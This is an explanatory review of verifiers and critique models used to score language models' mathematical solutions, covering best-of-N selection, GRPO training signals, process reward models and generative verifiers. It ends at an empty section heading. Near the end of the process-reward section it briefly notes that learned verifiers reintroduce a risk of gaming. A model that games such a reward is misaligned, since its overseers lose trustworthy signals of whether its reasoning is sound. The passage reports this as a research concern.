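# Critique models as reward estimators for language models' mathematical reasoning

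## Generators, verifiers and rewards: the background

A generator is a language model that writes a solution to a problem, and a verifier is any model that judges whether the solution is correct. A critique model, or critic, is a language model that acts as a verifier and also writes out what is wrong with the solution. Mathematics suits research on critics because a program can check the answers to many mathematical problems, so researchers can measure how often a critic's judgment is right.

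A judgment can help choose among several solutions, serve as a reward in training the generator, or guide a revision. Common complaints about these practices are that a score alone doesn't identify what the generator should fix, and that running a second model takes a lot of compute.

### Many solutions to one problem

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/γ), where γ is a setting called the temperature. At temperature zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token, so it writes the same solution on every run. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random with these probabilities, so ten runs on one problem can produce ten different solutions, some right and some wrong.

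Wrong solutions often look fine. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a set of grade-school problems. Tim cancels a cable package that costs $60 a month and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs him $10. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. How much does he save? Hulu and Disney Plus together cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, Netflix brings the total to $26, and Tim saves $34. The wrong solution misreads $10 as the price of the pair, so it gets $8 for the pair after the discount, $18 with Netflix, and a saving of $42. Apart from that misreading, its arithmetic is correct. A verifier that outputs only a number scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while one that reasoned in writing first scored it 0.0015.

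Anyone with an answer key can mark the solution without reading its reasoning, since 42 is not 34. Researchers usually obtain training rewards this way, but matching answers doesn't check the reasoning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) labelled solutions by their final answers and noted that some reach the right answer through flawed steps. Answer keys don't work for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion and the whole text needs marking. There is also no key when a user brings a new problem. Verifiers are therefore most useful for proofs and new problems. In training on short-answer problems, they compete with answer matching, which takes almost no compute and rarely misjudges the final answer.

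### Three uses of a judgment

Selection is the oldest of the uses described here. In best-of-N, the generator samples N solutions, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system's accuracy depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of N is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 25%, four samples include a correct solution about 68% of the time, so a perfect verifier would raise accuracy to 68% from the 25% expected of a random pick.

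Sampling more solutions does not always help when the verifier is imperfect. Cobbe and colleagues normally ranked 100 solutions per problem. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to about 400 solutions and then declined. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

A system can also choose an answer without a verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that several lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, whereas errors tend to produce different answers. The vote fails when enough solutions make the same error. If six of ten solutions to Tim's problem overlook "each", self-consistency returns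 $42, whereas a sound verifier would return $34. Still, the vote needs no second model, which makes it the natural baseline for any verifier on short-answer problems. It can't be used directly for proofs, which have no short answer to count.

In refinement, the generator receives the problem, its earlier solution and a critique, and writes a new solution. A useful critique of Tim's case would point out that the discount applies to two services at $10 each, so the pair costs $16, not $8. In best-of-N and the ordinary form of reward training, only the critic's numerical score is used. The critic may write a paragraph before its verdict, which can make the verdict more accurate, but the generator never sees that paragraph.

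The uses also differ in how long their effects last. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback given while a model is answering, which redirects one attempt without changing the model, from feedback used in training, which changes the model's weights. A bad critique during refinement can spoil one answer, but a bad reward during training can alter the answers to every later problem.

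### How a reward becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning the generator writes solutions, receives rewards, and undergoes an update that makes the better-rewarded solutions more probable. The update needs a baseline, some notion of what reward to expect on this problem, because a success on a hard problem carries more information than a success on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the generator's other attempts. It samples a group of G solutions to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

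advantage of solution i = reward of solution i − average reward of the group

Suppose the generator tries Tim's problem four times and gets the correct answer, $34, once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the correct solution an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so the update pushes the probability of all its tokens up if the solution is correct and down if it is wrong. This is crude, because a wrong solution may correctly state that Netflix costs $10, and that sentence gets the same penalty as the misreading.

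*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops this step because dividing gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Dropping it does not affect the case that matters most for critics.

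When all four solutions in a group fail, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and every advantage is 0, so the generator gets no training signal from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot help, since that is also 0. A group of four successes provides no signal either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of either outcome as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a solution is correct and G is the group size. For groups of four, this is about 32% when p is 25% and about 81% when p is 5%.

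Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent, based on measured solve rates for 215,608 problems. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tracked only the all-wrong groups while training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Even with 16 attempts per problem, nearly 45% of groups contained no correct solution early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end.

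Researchers have found ways to extract some signal from these groups without a critic. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces *DeepSeekMath*'s group average, which causes the problem, with a fixed reference, so that every wrong solution gets −1 regardless of the others in its group. Feng and colleagues instead penalise wrong solutions more heavily when the generator assigned them higher probability, and report better results than plain GRPO on competition problems. Neither method uses information about where a solution went wrong.

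A verifier with graded scores can also break the tie, but it may favor a wrong solution. Suppose all four solutions to Tim's problem are wrong and the verifier scores the $42 solution 0.999 and the rest 0. The misreading then has an advantage of about 0.75, so training reinforces it, which is worse than having no training signal from the problem.

The word "critic" already has a different meaning in reinforcement learning. In Proximal Policy Optimization, the method from which GRPO descends, the critic is a value network, which estimates how much reward to expect from a partly written solution. This estimate serves as the baseline, and the network writes no critiques. It is typically about as large as the generator, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as a substantial burden on memory and computation. GRPO removes the value network and uses the group average as the baseline instead. From here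 on, "critic" means only a model that writes critiques. Adding one to GRPO, however, brings back a second model of the kind that GRPO was designed to avoid.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

A verifier is useful only if it is better at recognising a correct solution than the generator is at writing one. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verification is generally the simpler task. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a possible reason: a model checking a solution only has to confirm that each inference in it is valid, while a model solving the problem has to find the whole chain of inferences from the premises to the conclusion.

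The argument is sound for an ideal checker but less secure for a language model, which may misread the problem when checking for the same reason it misread it when solving. A model that overlooks "each" will find nothing wrong with the $8 bundle. The generation-verification gap, the extent to which a model judges solutions better than it produces them, therefore needs to be measured in each case.

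Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned it into a quantity. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of generator f. Let a verifier g score f's solutions, and reweight them so that those with high scores count for more; the simplest version discards everything below a threshold. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f after reweighting by g) − J(f)

If 25% of a generator's solutions are correct and 40% of the solutions the filter keeps are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. If the filter keeps correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate, the gap is zero.

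Song and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem and had each model score its own. For the weakest models, including two with half a billion parameters and the older Llama-2 with 7 billion, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every scoring method, although these models could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. When one model checked another's solutions, the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. These verifiers were base models working from a few examples in the prompt, so the results don't show how much a verifier would improve with training.

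Later evidence is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain little from checking their own solutions, and that checking by a model from a different family often helps more. Models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, as one would expect if solver and checker miss the same errors.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three generators judged the steps of their own solutions to hard problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows that the models did better than a verifier that accepts every step, which would score exactly the generator's own success rate. It does not establish that they could reliably find the errors, because a verifier that rejects every step would also beat that rate where most steps are wrong.

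### The benchmarks

The experiments repeatedly use four kinds of problem set. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Solutions take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The problem about Tim's cable package comes from the test portion.

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5 and answers that a program can mark by exact match. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%, according to *Findings of MEGA* (2025). Many papers use MATH-500, a set of 500 randomly selected test problems.

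The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Each exam has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the median contestant solves between four and six. There are two exams a year, so a year's set has only 30 problems, and each one changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. Small differences on AIME therefore deserve little weight unless the experimenters averaged over many runs.

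Olympiad problems require proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six each year, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists other proof contests on which researchers test models, including the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam Competition for undergraduates. Because a grader has to read the argument, these contests are especially well suited to a critic, but checking the critic's judgments is also especially laborious.

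Current models have saturated the short-answer benchmarks. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a public leaderboard, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April 2026, at 98.13%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. The easier GSM8K and MATH no longer separate the best models either. Proof problems remained difficult a little longer. *MathArena* (2025) reported scores below 40% on the 2025 IMO for the models it evaluated. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved full marks on that year's problems.

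Much of the evidence on critics comes from weaker generators than these. Zhang and colleagues, for example, started from a model that solved 73% of GSM8K, which left plenty of errors for a verifier to catch. A large gain from that starting point is weak evidence about how much a verifier would help a generator that hardly ever fails on the same problems.

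## Scoring a solution with a single number

The verifier that gave Tim's $42 solution a score of 0.999 is a discriminative verifier, which means that a number is its only output. Its input is the problem followed by a candidate solution, with no answer key. From this text the network computes a real number z, and the sigmoid function converts z into a score r between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

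When z is 0 the score is 0.5, and when z is about 7 it is 0.999. The training data are solutions with labels, y = 1 for a correct solution and y = 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Because y is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. The $42 solution is wrong, so its loss is −log(1 − r), which is 0.01 at a score of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5 and 6.9 at 0.999. Confident errors therefore produce the largest losses. If the network cannot distinguish between the solutions in a batch and 30% of them are correct, its loss is lowest when it scores them all 0.3. Researchers can therefore read r as the probability that a solution is correct, but only for solutions like those in the training data. With harder problems or a different generator, a score of 0.9 may no longer mean a 90% chance of being correct.

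### The 2021 recipe

Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern for training such a verifier. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems for two epochs (passes through the data) to obtain a generator. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, giving about 750,000 labelled solutions. The verifier was a second network that started from the generator's weights and trained on these solutions for one epoch. Its loss was mean squared error, (y − r)², but switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. At test time, the verifier picked the solution it scored highest out of 100 for each new problem.

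They deliberately kept the generator's training short. With more epochs, its single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was correct peaked within the first few epochs, because the model grew overconfident and its samples became too alike. A verifier needs varied solutions to choose from. They also used separate networks to limit the generator's training and prevent overfitting, though they thought one network could in principle both generate and verify solutions.

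With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain from verification with that from making the model 30 times larger. This estimate comes from GPT-3-era models, and the smaller system generated and scored 100 solutions for every one the larger model wrote. On small training sets, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the verifier memorising answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

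"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" compared two verifiers, both trained to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. The token-level verifier, which was the default, made a prediction after every token, while the solution-level verifier made a single prediction at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up ahead, while the solution-level verifier soon overfitted. The paper suggested that predicting throughout pushes the network to judge the reasoning and not just remember the answer. However, the solution-level verifier reached a similar level with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. Much of the token-level advantage was therefore probably protection against overfitting.

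They also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they inferred that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse cues. In *Math-Shepherd*, however, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that using a 7-billion-parameter verifier to choose among a 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions gave worse results than a simple majority vote. The two findings are compatible because a system with a strong generator can outperform one with a weak generator even when its small verifier chooses answers less accurately than a majority vote would.

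The decline Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples also seems to depend on the verifier. Wang and colleagues tested up to 256 samples and found that accuracy kept rising with 70-billion-parameter verifiers but fell with 7-billion-parameter ones. Taking a vote among the top-scoring solutions partly remedies the decline. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by using the top three to five of 100 samples, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

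Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, changed both the data and the loss. Over three rounds, the generator wrote 16 solutions per problem, then trained on its correct ones, so the verifier's training data came to include the mistakes of progressively better generators. The verifier learned from pairs, each with a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

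loss = −log σ(s(correct) − s(wrong)), where s(solution) = β log [V(solution) / G(solution)]

Here σ is the sigmoid, V is the probability that the verifier assigns to the text of the solution, G is the probability that the original fine-tuned model assigns to it, and β is a constant. Reducing the loss makes correct solutions more probable relative to wrong ones. At test time, V is the score. It can rank solutions to the same problem, but its values can't be compared across problems because V is not the probability that a solution is correct.

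On GSM8K, an ordinary verifier trained on the same data stopped making good use of extra candidates after four, whereas the DPO verifier improved up to about 16. For both verifiers, training changed only small add-on weights (LoRA adapters), which may have put the ordinary one at a disadvantage compared with Cobbe and colleagues' fully trained networks. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the DPO verifier as a generator and found that it got worse at solving problems after a few updates. This gives some support for keeping the generator and verifier separate, at least with this loss.

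### Scoring each step

Each of these verifiers produces an outcome reward, a single score for a whole solution. A process reward model scores each step, using the same sigmoid and loss but with one label per step. Cobbe and colleagues' token-level verifier is not a process reward model, since its labels contain no information about individual steps.

Best-of-N requires one number per solution, even when a model scores each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score instead. Multiplication penalizes long solutions. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, the product is 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95.

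Getting the labels is the harder problem. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines its labels by the position of the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. In Tim's case, for example, adding $10 for Netflix to the mistaken $8 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

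Lightman and colleagues trained their large models from GPT-4. Choosing among many samples, the process model solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems, while an outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The two models had learned from different solutions, though. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, and the markers who labelled the process model's set had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier process model rated highly.

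Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, in which a large process model labeled the solutions in place of human markers. The small models all trained on the same sets of solutions, and step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. If a ten-step solution is labeled only "wrong", the network has to work out which step failed. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so another such label adds little information.

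Wang and colleagues replaced the human markers with sampling. To label a step, a model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times, eight in their main experiments. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, and the soft label is the fraction that do. Suppose the completer starts from the mistaken "$8 for the pair" and, in one continuation out of eight, corrects the misreading and reaches $34. The hard label is then 1 and the soft label 0.125, although the step is wrong. A correct step can also get a 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the problem.

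A human label is a judgment of the step itself, while a continuation label estimates how likely one particular model is to succeed from there. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a value model, the kind of network that Proximal Policy Optimization uses as its baseline, also predicts this likelihood.

How much the two kinds of label differ depends on the problems. Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found the hard labels 86% accurate with four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer. More continuations made the labels less accurate, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K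 and found only 61% to 67% agreement across seven completers, with no improvement from larger ones. Part of the gap surely arises because MATH is harder than GSM8K. Another part may arise because the completers in the 86% test had trained on the same problems they were tested on. When Wang and colleagues removed those problems from the training set, the labels became markedly worse.

A process model trained on noisy labels can still rank solutions usefully. With 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek generator, Wang and colleagues' process model reached 47.0% on MATH-500, against 45.3% for an outcome model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, got less favourable results when they trained process models on labels from different sources. They measured best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and the F1 score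 on ProcessBench, which requires the verifier to locate the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. This F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
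| Judgments by a language model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human marking, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| No verifier, majority vote of eight | none | none | 66.2% |

The process model trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors and used the least data, yet no process model beat majority voting in best-of-8 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that best-of-N checks only the final answer, and generators often reach a right answer through flawed steps. A process model that correctly gives such a solution a low score may therefore do worse on best-of-N. Best-of-8 accuracy also differed little between the models, so it is a poor test of whether a process model can find errors.

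Later work has mostly tried to clean up the automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which continuations and a language-model judge gave the same location for the error. Training on the remaining 40% or so of the data worked about as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels. Xie and colleagues discard the credit from any continuation that explicitly corrects the step, then use the process model to revise labels that conflict strongly with its predictions. Their F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 57.4, below the 73.5 they report for Qwen's released model of the same size. In their selection test, the Qwen model barely beat a vote among eight solutions, 76.1% to 75.8%. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids repeated continuations and reports better error detection than with sampled labels.

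By August 2026, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) described learned reward models as a supplement to outcome checks and noted that automatic step labels can still be worse than human or language-model judgments. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more fundamentally that a process reward model is itself a learned verifier, so it brings back the opacity and risk of gaming that answer matching had removed. Early training results don't settle whether process rewards are better than answer matching. Wang and colleagues used process rewards to raise a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a learned outcome reward, but they did not report a run with plain answer matching as the reward.

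### When correct solutions are rare

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. On a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time, 1,000 samples contain 300 correct solutions, of which the verifier accepts 240, and 700 wrong ones, of which it accepts 140. An accepted solution is then correct 240 times in 380, or about 63% of the time. On a problem that the generator solves 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 8 of the 10 correct solutions and 198 of the 990 wrong ones, so an accepted solution is correct only about 4% of the time. For a success rate p:

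share of accepted solutions that are correct = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

The verifier is equally good in both cases. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by four, but at a 1% success rate that only raises them from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99. As a training reward, it would then credit about 25 wrong solutions for each correct one. Drawing more samples doesn't improve the share of accepted solutions that are correct, because the numbers of correct and wrong ones grow in proportion. For an accepted solution to be as likely right as wrong at this success rate, the verifier could accept no more than about 0.8% of wrong solutions.

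Verifiers therefore need to be much stricter on hard problems, but in practice they tend to get worse on them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the process model trained on human labels located the error in 53% of flawed GSM8K solutions but in only 30% of flawed solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A verifier's accuracy on problems the generator often solves is a poor guide to its value on problems the generator almost never solves.

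The calculation is too pessimistic for best-of-N in one respect, because it treats all accepted solutions alike. Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring solution, which can be far more reliable than the average accepted one. Lightman and colleagues report that their process model regularly picked correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. On those problems, its top scores must have separated correct from incorrect solutions much better than four to one. A majority vote would rarely choose the right answer when so few solutions are correct.

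### Checking answers by rule or by model

Programs that match answers can make mistakes because one answer can take many forms. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a rule may treat as different. Some rule-based checkers use computer algebra to recognise equivalent expressions, but they can also fail. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), one such checker rejected −4in when the reference answer was −4ni, because of the order of the symbols and the way the reference typeset i.

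The alternative is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and have it decide whether the two answers agree. This is easier than a discriminative verifier's task, because the model has the reference answer, but it is still not trivial. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such checkers on about 4,000 expert-level questions, roughly a quarter of them in mathematics, with long responses from a reasoning model. The largest specially trained checker, xVerify-9B-C, was right on about 83% of the mathematics items, compared with 96% in chemistry. It recognised only 54% of the correct mathematics answers when limited to a very short output, and 65% when allowed a long one. Under the short limit, a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recognised 92% of them but was right on only 78% of items overall, because it also accepted more wrong answers.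 Rejecting correct answers also harms GRPO training, because if the checker rejects the only correct answer in a group, the whole group is scored as wrong.

Aggarwal and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, scored a rule-based checker, the program math-verify. They used 168 answers, such as equations, sets and matrices, on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Human annotators sided with o3 in 94% of cases and with math-verify in 6%. Because the set contains only disagreements, the 6% doesn't measure math-verify's accuracy on ordinary answers. A general model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the annotators 92% of the time on the same set.

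Aggarwal and colleagues also measured how the choice of checker affects training. They trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO and averaged its scores over mathematics and science benchmarks. When the training problems had mostly numerical answers, the average was 28.7% with math-verify, a rule-based checker, and 30.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model. For such problems, math-verify does nearly as well and needs almost no compute. When the answers were complex expressions, the average was 16.3% with math-verify and 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B. A third checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare answers, had agreed with the annotators on 83% of the disputed cases, far more often than math-verify. But training on the complex expressions with its rewards lowered the average from 13.3% before training to 9.5%.

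## Verifiers that write their reasons before scoring

A generative verifier produces text, so unlike a discriminative one, it can redo a calculation or restate the question before reaching a verdict. Best-of-N and GRPO still need a number, so the text has to end in something a program can convert into one.

### From a verdict to a reward

In *Generative Verifiers*, the source of the example about Tim's cable package, Zhang and colleagues use the probability of a single word. The verifier reads the problem x, the solution y and a question I: "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that its next word is "Yes":

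r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Training is ordinary fine-tuning, with "Yes" as the next word after a correct solution and "No" after a wrong one. The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word alone because it can rank two solutions that both get a "Yes".

This change makes little difference by itself. In best-of-N, the direct version did about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better. But the model can still write text, so it can reason before it answers. Given the instruction "Let's verify step by step" (I_CoT below), it first writes a rationale v, which is a check of the solution in words, and then answers the question:

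r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v, I), where v is sampled from p(v | x, y, I_CoT)

Sampling makes the rationales differ, and some contain mistakes. The verifier therefore writes K of them and averages the resulting probabilities:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v_1, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v_K, I)]

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. Their main results use K = 32. A discriminative verifier gives the same score every time, so running it 32 times would not help.

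Tim's $42 solution, which the discriminative verifier scored 0.999, averaged 0.0015 across 32 rationales. The 32 probabilities of "Yes" therefore add up to about 0.048, so none of them can exceed about 5%. The rationale printed in the paper identifies the misreading at the third step. It gives the cost of the two services as $20 together and $16 after the discount, then corrects the later steps to $26 and $34.

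A harder example, from MATH, went less well. The problem asks for the slope and intercept of the line given by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t. The solution correctly substitutes t = (x − 8)/2 but then simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.827 and the generative one 0.438, only just below the 0.5 threshold for acceptance. Fourteen confident acceptances and 18 confident rejections would produce the same average, so a verifier that wrote only one rationale could easily have accepted the solution. In best-of-N, a score of 0.438 does no harm if some correct solution scores higher, but as a reward in a GRPO group where every solution is wrong, it could still reinforce the error. Both verifiers had trained only on GSM8K, so this problem was well outside their training data.

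In another of the paper's examples, the discriminative verifier made the opposite mistake, giving a score of 0.04 to a correct solution to a weight-loss problem. The generative verifier accepted the solution in its rationale.

### Where the training rationales come from

Answer matching labels a solution right or wrong but gives no reason, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model that wrote the solutions, write the explanations too. The simplest method is to have a model check each solution, then keep only the rationales whose verdicts match the answer key. They found that this leaves many poor rationales, because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. Suppose that 40 of 100 rationales identify the real reason and the other 60 are worthless and end in a guess. The filter keeps the 40 good ones and about 30 of the worthless ones, so more than two-fifths of the training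 set is worthless. The same kind of filter works better on solutions, since a guess at a numerical answer is rarely right.

They therefore also gave the model a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that reached the right answer, and told it to use the reference to find wrong steps. They then filtered the rationales by verdict. They also discarded all the rationales for a solution unless more than half agreed with the answer checker. Widespread disagreement can mean that the checker misread the answer, or that the solution reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

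The reference solution only helps write the rationales. The verifier never receives it as input, in training or afterwards, because new problems come without one. Verifiers trained on reference-guided rationales did significantly better than those trained on unguided ones. Training on several rationales per solution also worked better than training on one, perhaps because it kept the verifier from overfitting to the errors in any one rationale. Adding some correct solutions to the training data helped too, but adding too many made the verifier worse.

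The recipe affected how the verifier checks solutions. Its rationales often put an "Expected Answer" beside each step, although it has no reference to copy from, so it is partly solving the problem again. In Tim's case, this produced the $16. This re-solving also suggests that the verifier will struggle to check problems it can't solve. The verifier can also give faulty reasons for a correct verdict. In an example about ice cream, its rationale correctly rejects the solution, but it calculates a total of six scoops and then gives the answer as four.

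### The gains in best-of-N

In the best-known results from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored each one using 32 rationales. Having the verifier choose among 16 solutions per problem raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH-500, choosing among 32 raised it from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems.

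The 73% and 28% are the generator's accuracy with a single attempt. Some of each gain would therefore come from any reasonable way of choosing among 16 or 32 attempts. The paper's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, give a better idea of what the rationales add because they include the discriminative verifier's accuracy:

| MMLU subject | Single attempt | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
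|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the generative verifier gained 15.6 points over a single attempt and the discriminative verifier gained 12.1, so writing reasons added 3.5 points. The advantage of writing reasons was much smaller than the headline figures, and it grew with the difficulty of the subject.

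On MATH, the generative verifier needed about five solutions to match the discriminative verifier's performance with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. This comparison counts only the solutions generated, not the 32 rationales the generative verifier writes for each one.

### A written check for every step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, applied the idea to process rewards. For each step, their verifier writes an analysis and then a short Python script that tests the step. A program runs the script and adds its output to the text. The reward for step t is again the probability of "Yes":

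r_t = p(Yes | problem, steps 1 to t, earlier checks and outputs, v_t, f_t)

Here v_t is the analysis and code for step t, and f_t is the output of the code. As before, the verifier can write several checks and average the scores.

They also changed the step labels, because one lucky continuation can give a wrong step a hard label of 1. Zhao and colleagues compared the success rate after the step with the rate before it:

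relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose four of eight continuations succeed before Tim's misreading and one of eight after it. The hard label is 1, but the ratio is 0.25, so the new label is 0. On ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating the first wrong step, these labels raised the verifier's F1 from 73.2 to 75.2. A stricter threshold of 1 lowered it to 72.3, probably because chance variation in the continuations often pushes a sound step's ratio slightly below 1.

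QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote the checks used for training. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution in which a language-model judge's verdict on any step differed from the relative-progress label. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems.

With 7 billion parameters, GenPRM scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 when eight checks were averaged. Qwen's discriminative process models scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, so GenPRM needed the extra checks to beat a model ten times its size. QwQ-32B scored 83.7 on the same benchmark without special training as a verifier. GenPRM thus put much of a larger model's checking ability into a smaller one. It learned from 23,000 examples, compared with about 344,000 for the Qwen models, but these counts don't reflect how much QwQ-32B contributed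 to each of GenPRM's examples.

### Learning to check from the verdict alone

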